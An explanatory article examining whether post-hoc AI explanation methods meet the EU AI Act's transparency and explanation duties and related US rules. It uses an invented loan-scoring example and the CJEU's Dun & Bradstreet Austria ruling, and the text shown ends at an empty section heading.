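# Can Post-Hoc Explanations Meet EU and US Rules on AI Transparency?

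## The two legal regimes and what a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output that a separate method computes after training, without changing the model. Banks, employers and public agencies use these explanations because many of the models that help them decide on loans, jobs and benefits are too complicated for anyone to read. A bank often cannot see why its model gave an applicant a low score, because the model may combine the results of hundreds of decision trees or consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing on their own.

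Lawmakers have begun to require explanations for decisions made with AI. The EU's AI Act gives some of the people harmed by these decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", according to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. For an organisation with a model it cannot interpret, a post-hoc method is the obvious source of those explanations. Lawyers and engineers may well disagree about whether that is good enough, because they want explanations for different purposes. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that researchers often mean a technical account of an algorithm, while in law, explanations are a means to accountability, human control and respect for rights. A feature-by-feature breakdown might satisfy an engineer without giving a refused applicant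 any grounds to challenge the decision.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state. It covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever those companies are based, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems such as credit scoring. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed most of those duties until December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas such as employment, and until August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

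The American rules at issue are much weaker. They consist of executive orders, which are the president's instructions to federal agencies, and the White House budget office's guidance to those agencies. An order can bind an office that pays out federal benefits, but not a private bank, which has to follow other law, such as the credit statutes. A new president can also revoke an order by signing another, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with the main order on AI, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2023.

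### Models, features and a loan formula

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so the reason for any result is somewhere in the code, whereas nobody writes the rules of a trained model. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, makes this contrast in a non-binding guide to the Act. This difference is why a model's outputs are hard to explain. During training, an algorithm works through past cases (say, earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them) and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the recorded results reasonably well. The trained model is a function that turns inputs into an output.

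Each input is a feature, such as income or age. For decisions about people, the output is usually a score or a probability. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe the standard arrangement, in which the model scores a person and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The threshold is often a business decision. An explanation method can help explain why someone scored 30, but it does little to explain why the bank set the threshold at 50.

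An invented lending model will serve as the running example. It has three features, each of which is either 1 or 0. I is 1 for a high income, D is 1 for low debt and T is 1 for a long time in the same job. The model computes

score = 20 + 10·I + 10·D + 30·I·D + 10·T

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. The applicant has a low income, high debt and a long job tenure, so I = 0, D = 0 and T = 1. The score is 30, and the bank refuses the loan.

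The term 30·I·D is an interaction. It adds 30 points only when income is high and debt is low, so the number of points a high income adds depends on the debt. Complex models tend to contain many such interactions, while this one has only one. No real lender would use the formula, but it allows only eight different applicants, so readers can work out every score by hand and compare what an explanation method reports with what the model computes.

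The formula is transparent to anyone who can see it, so the example assumes that neither the loan officer nor the applicant can, and that the officer can only enter features and read the scores. Staff who use a vendor's model are often in this position.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Some models need no explanation method. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls a model interpretable when a person can understand it from its own structure, without any approximation added later. One-page scorecards and small decision trees qualify. AESIA calls such models "white box" and includes linear regressions and decision trees among them. It classifies decision forests and neural networks as "black box".

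Many post-hoc methods treat the model as a black box. According to *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, these general-purpose methods usually examine pairs of inputs and outputs and have no access to the model's internal weights. A typical method feeds the model many variants of a case, records the outputs, and builds a simpler explanation from them. The explanation might list how much each feature contributed to the output, or state what would have had to differ for the output to change.

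Günther and colleagues give an example of a counterfactual explanation. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account applies for a loan, and an automated system rejects her application. The bank explains that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000. The method generated this explanation by looking for a case close to hers that the model would approve.

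A scorecard is the calculation itself, though people can misread it. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. Faithfulness is researchers' term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Even a correct explanation can mislead. The applicant in the example plans to save $5,000 a year and come back at 34, but Günther and colleagues point out that the letter doesn't guarantee that the model would approve a 34-year-old with the same balance.

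Whether something counts as a post-hoc explanation depends on how it is used. Sovrano and colleagues exclude decision trees from their review when the tree itself makes the predictions, but include them when someone has fitted the tree to imitate a black box. The same if-then rules can be the actual model at one bank and an approximation of the model at another, and a customer who saw only the rules could not tell which.

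Researchers also disagree about vocabulary. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) found that some use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably while others strongly object to doing so. This matters when reading the AI Act, which requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, be able to "interpret" its output. The legislators did not necessarily have the technical sense in mind, and may have meant only that a loan officer should know what a score of 30 means.

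Designers can also avoid the need for post-hoc explanations by choosing a model that is easy to interpret. AESIA advises them to pick the simplest model that meets the need. In its worked example, a system that grants financial aid to poor families, it chooses decision trees and linear regressions and rules out neural networks, because the extra accuracy might not matter enough there to justify the loss of transparency. The need for post-hoc explanations therefore usually follows from an earlier choice of model, generally made for accuracy.

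Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour. Confusing the two can do harm. A global explanation of the loan model could truthfully list income among the most important features, but this would be worthless as advice to the applicant because a high income alone would raise the score only to 40. AESIA adds a useful intermediate level, where officials compare decisions on a group of similar families to see whether the system treats them alike.

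### What "transparency" covers

The closest thing to a definition of transparency in EU law is in *Recital 27* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. It repeats a formula from 2019 expert guidelines that covers traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with AI, telling deployers what a system can and cannot do, and informing affected people of their rights. When judging explanation methods, it helps to separate giving notice, documenting the system, and giving reasons for a decision.

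Notice means telling people that AI is in use. The bank does this by adding a line to its application form. Nobody needs to understand the model to write that line, and no explanation method would improve it.

Documentation describes a system in general, including its purpose, training data, accuracy and the circumstances in which it performs badly. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, knows most of this from building and testing it. Engineers can measure accuracy, for instance, by running the model on past cases with known results and counting the mistakes, without knowing why the mistakes occur. The Act's list of what instructions for use must contain ranges from the provider's contact details to the hardware the system needs. Only a few entries concern explaining or interpreting outputs, and these are the ones a post-hoc method could help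 with.

An explanation method can supply only part of the reasons for a single decision. Suppose a loan officer looked at the score of 30 and then refused the loan. The bank can report whether its procedure was to follow the score automatically or weigh it against other things, and the officer can state any grounds of their own. But to explain why this applicant's features led to a 30, someone has to read the model or apply an explanation method to it.

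AESIA's aid example shows why the other two activities cannot replace giving reasons. In the example, families apply for help and receive only a "NO". A family might know that an AI system assessed its application, and the authority might have a flawless technical file, but the family would still not know what counted against it or what would change the answer.

AESIA's definition of transparency is far more demanding than the recital's. AESIA describes a system that everyone who builds or deals with it can fully interpret and understand, while the recital uses the milder word "appropriate", which allows for less than full understanding. Few black-box systems could meet AESIA's definition, even with post-hoc explanations.

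American policy has used similar language. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from 2022, includes "notice and explanation" among its five principles, as Mondaq's *The Legal Implications of Transparency Related to Artificial Intelligence* recounts. An agency could give notice with a sentence on a web page, but it would have the same difficulty as a European bank in providing the explanation.

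### Who receives the explanation

The deployer, which is the bank in the loan example, has to choose a system and decide how far to rely on it. Recital 72 of the AI Act refers to helping deployers choose the right system and understand its strengths and limitations. Deployers mainly need global information to do this. Explanations of many individual refusals would be a poor substitute for knowing that the model performs badly on, for example, self-employed applicants.

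A human overseer checks individual outputs and can overrule them, and needs help telling wrong outputs from right ones. Löfström and colleagues call this appropriate trust and count it among four widely accepted measures of explanation quality. They distinguish it from trust as such. A user who trusts the model completely will accept all of its errors, and an explanation that users find clear and satisfying may encourage such trust.

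The affected person, here the applicant, wants to know what happened and what to do about it. According to a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Others would rather fix the problem and apply again; Günther and colleagues describe an applicant who asks whether earning more would be enough. An applicant contesting a refusal must know what the model actually relied on, including anything that embarrasses the bank, while one who plans to reapply needs advice that will still hold in a year or two. Both need plain language, but the law does not necessarily require an explanation tailored to each reader. Sovrano and colleagues observe that a legal explanation may address an "average" customer.

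Regulators are in a much stronger position to check a company's explanations than anyone else outside it. The EU training chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes how market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can obtain documentation, data sets and in certain cases the source code of high-risk systems. An authority with that access, and staff who know how to use it, depends less on the bank's explanations and, unlike the applicant, can test whether they are true.

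The bank could hardly give the same material to every applicant. Companies worry that outsiders would use it to copy a model or learn to game it, and officials who see it have a duty to keep it confidential. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* therefore recommends layers, with a short account for most people and more technical detail for those who want it. It also acknowledges that the organisation would have difficulty keeping the layers consistent with one another.

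## What the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to explain

The AI Act spreads its rules on explanation over several articles, which differ in who must provide the information and who receives it. The European Commission, which proposed the law in 2021, cites the opacity of AI as a reason for it. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

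Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products (Annex I of the Act), as in robot-assisted surgery. Others are because Annex III lists their uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating borrowers. The loan model falls under Annex III. If the bank buys it from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, while a bank that builds its own model is both. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system someone else built may take on the provider's duties.

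### Technical documentation: Article 11 and Annex IV

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that shows how the system complies with the Act, and keep it up to date. This documentation is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some products. Article 11 does not give the bank or the applicant a right to see it.

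Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Here "parameters" probably means the factors that the system takes into account. Engineers use the word for a model's internal numbers, but there can be millions of those, and describing the relevance of each would not be useful. If so, the vendor of a scorecard can copy the answer from the scorecard, while the vendor of a black box needs to measure how much each feature matters across many cases, usually with a global post-hoc method. Annex IV therefore comes close to requiring an explanation method for black-box models, though it doesn't mention one.

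The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs, and record its reasoning. One provider might conclude that the bank's staff need a breakdown of every score, and another that a colour-coded scale is enough. An authority that disagreed could at least examine the provider's reasoning.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets small and medium-sized firms supply the Annex IV technical documentation on a simplified form, and extends this option to "small mid-caps". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these are firms with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in annual turnover. Many vendors of scoring and recruitment software presumably fall within those limits.

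### Instructions for use: Article 13

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer information. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems transparently enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The rest of the article covers the manual, which must contain information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear".

Article 13(3) lists what the manual must cover, and three of its entries concern explanation. The provider must, "where applicable", describe the system's technical capability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" and include information that enables deployers to interpret the output. The third entry has no such qualifier and requires the provider to describe the human oversight measures, including any technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

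The effect of "where applicable" is fairly clear for the first of these entries. If the vendor has built an explanation function into the loan model, the manual must describe it, but the entry doesn't oblige the vendor to build one. The qualifier makes less sense in the entry on interpreting the output, because Article 13(1) already requires that deployers of every high-risk system be able to interpret its output. Perhaps the drafters had in mind systems whose output needs no interpretation, such as an automatic brake. A vendor could hardly use a qualifier in a list of manual contents to escape the general rule in Article 13(1).

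How much Article 13 requires depends on what it means to "interpret" an output. Suppose the vendor's manual states that scores run from 20 to 80, gives the share of past borrowers at each score who defaulted, and warns that the model is less accurate for the self-employed. A loan officer could then interpret a score of 30 as a sign of high risk and treat it with suitable caution, but would still not know which of the applicant's features produced it.

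The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required enough transparency for providers and users to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". It defined transparency to mean that providers use "all technical means available" in the current state of the art to make the output interpretable. Users would also have needed to know enough about the system to explain its decisions to the people affected. Explanation methods were well known by 2023, so this wording would have required vendors to justify selling a black-box system without them.

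None of this is in Article 13 today. After negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states, the legislators returned to wording very close to the Commission's original 2021 sentence. The deletion is good evidence that they did not want to require every provider to use the best available explanation technique. It isn't conclusive, because EU judges start from a law's words, context and purpose and tend to use drafting history only as support.

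### Human oversight: Article 14

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that the people the deployer assigns to oversee it can do so effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 4, these people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, decide not to use it in a particular case, and override its output.

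The Act comes closest to naming post-hoc methods in one item on the list, which requires that overseers be able "to correctly interpret" the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The words "for example" make such tools one possible aid among several. The 2021 proposal was slightly firmer because it used "in particular" instead of "for example".

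The word "available" could refer to the tools that come with the system or to any that researchers have developed so far. Under the second reading, the standard would rise as methods improved, so a provider could not treat its choice of tools in 2027 as final.

"Correctly" may be the most important word in Article 14 for post-hoc explanations. The vendor of the loan model might add a tool that reports that the applicant scored 30 mainly because of her job tenure, even though her long tenure added 10 points to her score in the formula. An officer who relied on the tool would misinterpret the output, and the vendor would have made the oversight worse by supplying the tool. Article 14 therefore seems to require some degree of faithfulness from any explanation tool the provider relies on, although it sets no threshold or test.

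The same paragraph requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Explanation tools may make this bias worse. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini's 2024 survey of the debate, reports that Panigutti and colleagues listed this danger among the limits of current explanation methods, along with unstable explanations and the lack of a standard way to evaluate them. A provider that adds explanations to help officers interpret scores may therefore make the officers less likely to question those scores.

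### Whether the Act requires explainable models

Lawyers and researchers read Articles 13 and 14 very differently. On the most demanding reading, a provider may not sell a high-risk system unless people can explain how it arrives at its outputs. Nannini leans this way, describing the Act as requiring providers to ensure explanations of both how a system operates and its individual outputs. AESIA's definition of transparency, under which everyone who deals with a system can fully understand it, would have a similar effect. The best textual support for this reading is Article 13(1), which governs how providers design and develop the system. A provider that builds a system nobody can interpret has arguably broken that rule, even if the manual is good.

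This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. If every high-risk system had to explain its outputs, the drafters would have had no reason to write that the manual should describe this capability "where applicable". The reading would also restore much of what the legislators removed from the Parliament's draft.

On a more modest reading, deployers are entitled only to enough information to know what a score means, how often scores are wrong and when to distrust one. Most of the entries in Article 13(3) fit this reading well, since they concern purpose, accuracy, risks and hardware. The phrase "use it appropriately" fits too, because people use many instruments appropriately without knowing how they work. Article 14 is harder to reconcile with this reading, because an officer has to decide whether to override a particular applicant's score, and average error rates are little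 help in judging whether that score is wrong.

A third group of readers holds that the Act sets a goal and leaves the method to the provider. Panigutti and colleagues took this position in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft. They concluded that the draft neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black boxes, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight. Their view is informed but hardly neutral, because several of them worked for the Commission.

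Their position fits the final wording best because it accounts for the phrases "where applicable" and "for example", and for the absence of any named technique in the articles. Providers are free to choose the method, but they must still ensure that a loan officer can interpret the output correctly. For simple uses, a good manual may be enough. Where the officer has to judge individual cases, the provider of a black-box system will probably need some kind of explanation tool, and will have to show that it works.

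### Telling people that AI is involved: Articles 26 and 50

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to use the system according to the instructions, monitor its performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, describes these duties as a natural extension of what companies already do under data protection and employment law. The duties affect explanation tools indirectly. If the vendor supplies a chart of feature contributions with every score, the bank has to assign oversight to people who can already read the chart or train people to read it.

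Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. One of the Act's recitals adds that this notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and should mention the right to an explanation. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace.

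Article 50 applies to AI systems whatever their risk level. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes an exception where this is obvious from the context. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is recognising their emotions or sorting them into biometric categories. The disclosures under Articles 26 and 50 do not have to include reasons for a decision.

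### The right to an explanation: Article 86

Article 86 is the only provision that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this right, and the Parliament added it in 2023. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, call it a "full-fledged" right to explanation, in contrast with the long dispute over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains one.

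The right belongs to a person about whom a deployer has made a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the test is whether "they consider" the effect harmful, they do not have to prove harm before getting an explanation, which might help them prove it.

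The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which excludes many others. Patients have no right under Article 86 when a system is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, since such systems come under Annex I. Article 86 also excludes the Annex III systems that help run critical infrastructure such as roads and the water supply. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and it covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. Providers can also conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. The loan model's provider can't do this, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

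Even the words "on the basis of" are open to interpretation. Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. A bank whose officers weigh the score against an interview and three years of accounts might argue that it owes no explanation because its decision was not based mainly on the score. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot change it.

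If the conditions are met, the deployer must explain two things, one of which is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". The bank could do this without an explanation method, by describing how the model produces a score, the threshold of 50, and the officer's part in the procedure.

The other is "the main elements of the decision taken", which is much less clear. The decision is the bank's refusal, and the score is only an input to it. A bank could therefore argue that the main elements are only the score of 30 and the threshold of 50. A broader interpretation would also include the main reasons for the score, in this case the combination of low income and high debt. The Parliament's 2023 version supported the broader interpretation because it covered the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data", but the final text has neither phrase.

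The article's purpose also favours the generous interpretation. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who learns only that her score of 30 is below the cutoff of 50 can't tell whether the bank used the wrong income figure or relied on something unlawful, so she would have little to put in a complaint. If courts follow the recital, a bank with a black-box model will need a post-hoc method, or a vendor who can run one, to comply.

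Someone will also have to put the result into plain words. Dirutigliano and Baldini say an explanation starts as an "algorithmic explanation", which someone later translates into human terms. Even a perfect algorithmic explanation can be awkward to translate, because models work with correlations. Researchers have found, for example, that owning a dog correlates negatively with creditworthiness. A letter that gave the dog as a main element of the refusal might be entirely accurate, but the applicant would probably find it baffling, although it would give her something to dispute.

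Two further paragraphs of Article 86 narrow the right. It does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, as laws on policing may do, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR covers some fully automated decisions, so Article 86 is likely to matter most when an official makes the decision with a model's help. Dirutigliano and Baldini point to the directive on platform work, which gives people who work through apps a right to human review that includes an explanation. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a similar right when a lender assesses them automatically. The loan applicant might therefore get her explanation under another law, with Article 86 covering only what that law does not.

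Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the answer. Article 99(4), which lists provisions for which the Act itself sets maximum fines, also omits it. Member states therefore generally have to decide what happens to a deployer who ignores a request or sends a useless explanation, and the penalty may vary by country. By contrast, a bank that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

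### When only the provider has access to the model

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, but the deployer may know very little about the model. Dirutigliano and Baldini, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguish opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical training, and by the complexity of the model itself. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor may face all three at once. They call for different remedies, since hiring a data scientist would solve the lack of training but would not give the bank access to the vendor's trade secrets.

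The Act does more for providers in this position than for deployers. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and "technical access" it needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, the power to order "access to, and explanations relating to" the AI systems it supervises. A deployer such as a bank that has to answer a request under Article 86 has no equivalent right against its vendor, so it has to rely on the instructions for use and any terms it negotiated in its contract.

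Ordinary use of the system may still be enough to compute an explanation. In the running example, the loan officer can enter features and read scores. The applicant's real data give a score of 30. Changing only her income to high raises it to 40, as does changing only her debt to low. Changing both raises it to 80. After these four queries, the bank can truthfully write that the combination of low income and high debt kept her below the threshold. Many post-hoc methods automate this kind of probing, but a model with a hundred features has too many combinations to try them all, so the methods have to sample.

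Contracts can prevent even this, since a vendor who fears that customers will copy the model may limit the number of queries or forbid test cases. A credit bureau may calculate the features from its own records and send the bank only a score, leaving the bank no inputs to vary. The explanation then has to come from the bureau, and the bank would pass on to the applicant a statement it cannot check.

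Article 86 has no exception for deployers who cannot obtain an explanation. Nannini reports Selbst and Powles's argument that companies may not use a system that cannot meet the GDPR's requirements. This reasoning applies fairly well to the AI Act too, so it makes sense for a bank to check whether it can explain a model's scores before it signs the contract.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 postponement delayed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These sections contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties in Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. Article 50 is in another chapter and has applied since August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking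 the output.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the reform only allowed more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the rules on market surveillance and remedies, and the amended Article 113 does not postpone that chapter. On the face of the text, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, and an independent online edition of the Act gives the same date. The amended article does postpone the duty in Article 26 to tell people about the system, so applicants would have a right to an explanation sixteen months before banks had to give them that information.

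It is doubtful whether anyone could enforce the right during those months. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The European Commission describes the postponement as covering Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations", without making clear whether these include Article 86.

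Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems, including deployers, if the system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today falls into this group. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts these operators from the whole Act except the prohibited practices, and therefore from Article 86. That reading would also exempt high-risk chatbots from Article 50, which the legislators are very unlikely to have intended, so a court might limit the exemption to the high-risk chapter. Even so, an applicant who relied on Article 86 now would probably lose.

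The exemption will matter well beyond 2027 because, according to the amending regulation's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A vendor that sells its first copy of a scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years under the exemption, which would also cover the banks that buy it. Lenders do update their models, so whether they stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

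Official guidance has so far focused on other questions. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026 and published guidelines on Article 50 in July. According to the May draft, separate guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers. The technical standards that would give providers a safe way to comply are also late. By October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline listed only one, on quality management.

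The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so the Commission will have to explain what it means to interpret an output correctly. It may also choose to cover Article 86, but is not required to. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively decide what makes an explanation "clear and meaningful" under that article. The Court has already interpreted similar words in the GDPR.

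## What counts as a meaningful explanation under EU case law

No court appears to have decided yet what Article 86 of the AI Act requires. A district court in Sofia has referred two cases that raise the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), but neither is likely to settle it. In one, a phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the automatic calculation of the fees falls under Article 86. One of the referred questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". Annex III does not list phone billing, so the CJEU may never need to answer. The other case, summarised in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25,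 DZI*, is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert prepared a report with software that may have used AI. Smith (2026) concludes in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case can succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least for now.

However, the CJEU has interpreted a similar duty in the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, to give people who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

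### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

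It had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how the score came about. The vendor of the loan model could make the same statement about income, debt and job tenure, because each adds 10 points by itself. But the statement would leave out the 30 points that the model adds for a high income combined with low debt.

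Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged this in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
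- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as in an age band

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this against a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this material, a capable person could more or less rebuild the scoring system. The expert seems to have assumed a scorecard, in which each factor has its own value. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such values to disclose, unless someone uses a post-hoc method to estimate them.

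The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue. The information CK received suggested that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that any company could give a false explanation if people had no way to check it. It asked the CJEU how much CK was entitled to know and whether the explanation had to be one she could verify.

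### What the Court decided

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which varies between the language versions of the GDPR. Some versions stress that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important. The English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The court treated these meanings as complementary (paragraphs 40 to 43), so an explanation can fail because the data subject cannot understand it or because it leaves out something relevant.

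The judges then considered the purpose of the information. People facing a fully automated decision have the right to give their point of view and contest the decision, which is difficult if they don't know the reasons for it. In paragraph 57, the Court concluded that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This makes it very hard to sustain an earlier argument, which Radtke recalls in *Right to explanation*, that a general description of the system, the same for every applicant, would be enough.

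Paragraph 58 requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Under paragraph 59, sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Handing over the formula on the expert's list would therefore not by itself have met the duty. The duty also applies to interpretable models, so a bank with a long scorecard still has to tell the applicant in plain words how it arrived at her score.

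Paragraph 61 is the passage most directly relevant to black-box models. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and the controller must explain the processing even if it is complex. A bank therefore cannot answer a request by saying that nobody can interpret its model.

In paragraphs 64 and 65, the Court dealt with the conflicting accounts of CK's credit. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced a different profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result CK had received.

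The Court did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. It confirmed in paragraph 63 that she can check whether the company's data about her is correct, but that check would not show her how the model used the data.

Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing. An authority or judge may therefore see the formula when the applicant does not, and may be the only outsider able to compare it with the company's explanation.

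### Counterfactuals and the procedure "actually applied"

In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant's letter might state that with a high income and low debt she would have scored 80 instead of 30. Radtke reads the paragraph as accepting counterfactuals as an adequate response to the black-box problem. Radtke thinks they may also be suitable in other cases, although the Court was dealing with an odd one, a refusal despite a high and possibly incorrect score.

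The "actually applied" requirement is harder to meet. The applicant's letter would be true of the loan formula, but also of a very different model that ignores job tenure, gives 80 points to anyone with a high income and low debt, and gives everyone else 30. She would know what could have changed the result, but not which procedure the bank applied or whether her long job tenure counted at all. Paragraph 61 requires that she understand which of her data the bank used, so a single counterfactual may well not be enough.

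One way to reconcile paragraphs 58 and 62 is to treat 58 as a rule about content and 62 as advice about form. The wording of paragraph 62 supports this, because "transparent and intelligible" describes how easily someone can follow an explanation, not whether it is complete or correct. The suggestion to use counterfactuals is also tentative, as the Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". On the other hand, the judges would hardly have suggested counterfactuals if they thought these could never describe the procedure well enough. Counterfactuals also have the practical advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them by entering the altered data and seeing whether the result changes as stated.

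The judgment does not discuss explanations that approximate a model. CK complained that two results from the same company conflicted, and a court could limit "actually applied" to such cases. That reading would be generous to users of post-hoc methods. The company had given CK an account that did not match its own assessment, and judges who objected to that would probably also object to an account that misdescribed the model. Paragraph 62 supports feature attributions less than it supports counterfactuals, because attributions divide the credit for a score among the features without necessarily showing how the score would change if one of them changed.

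### When a score counts as a decision

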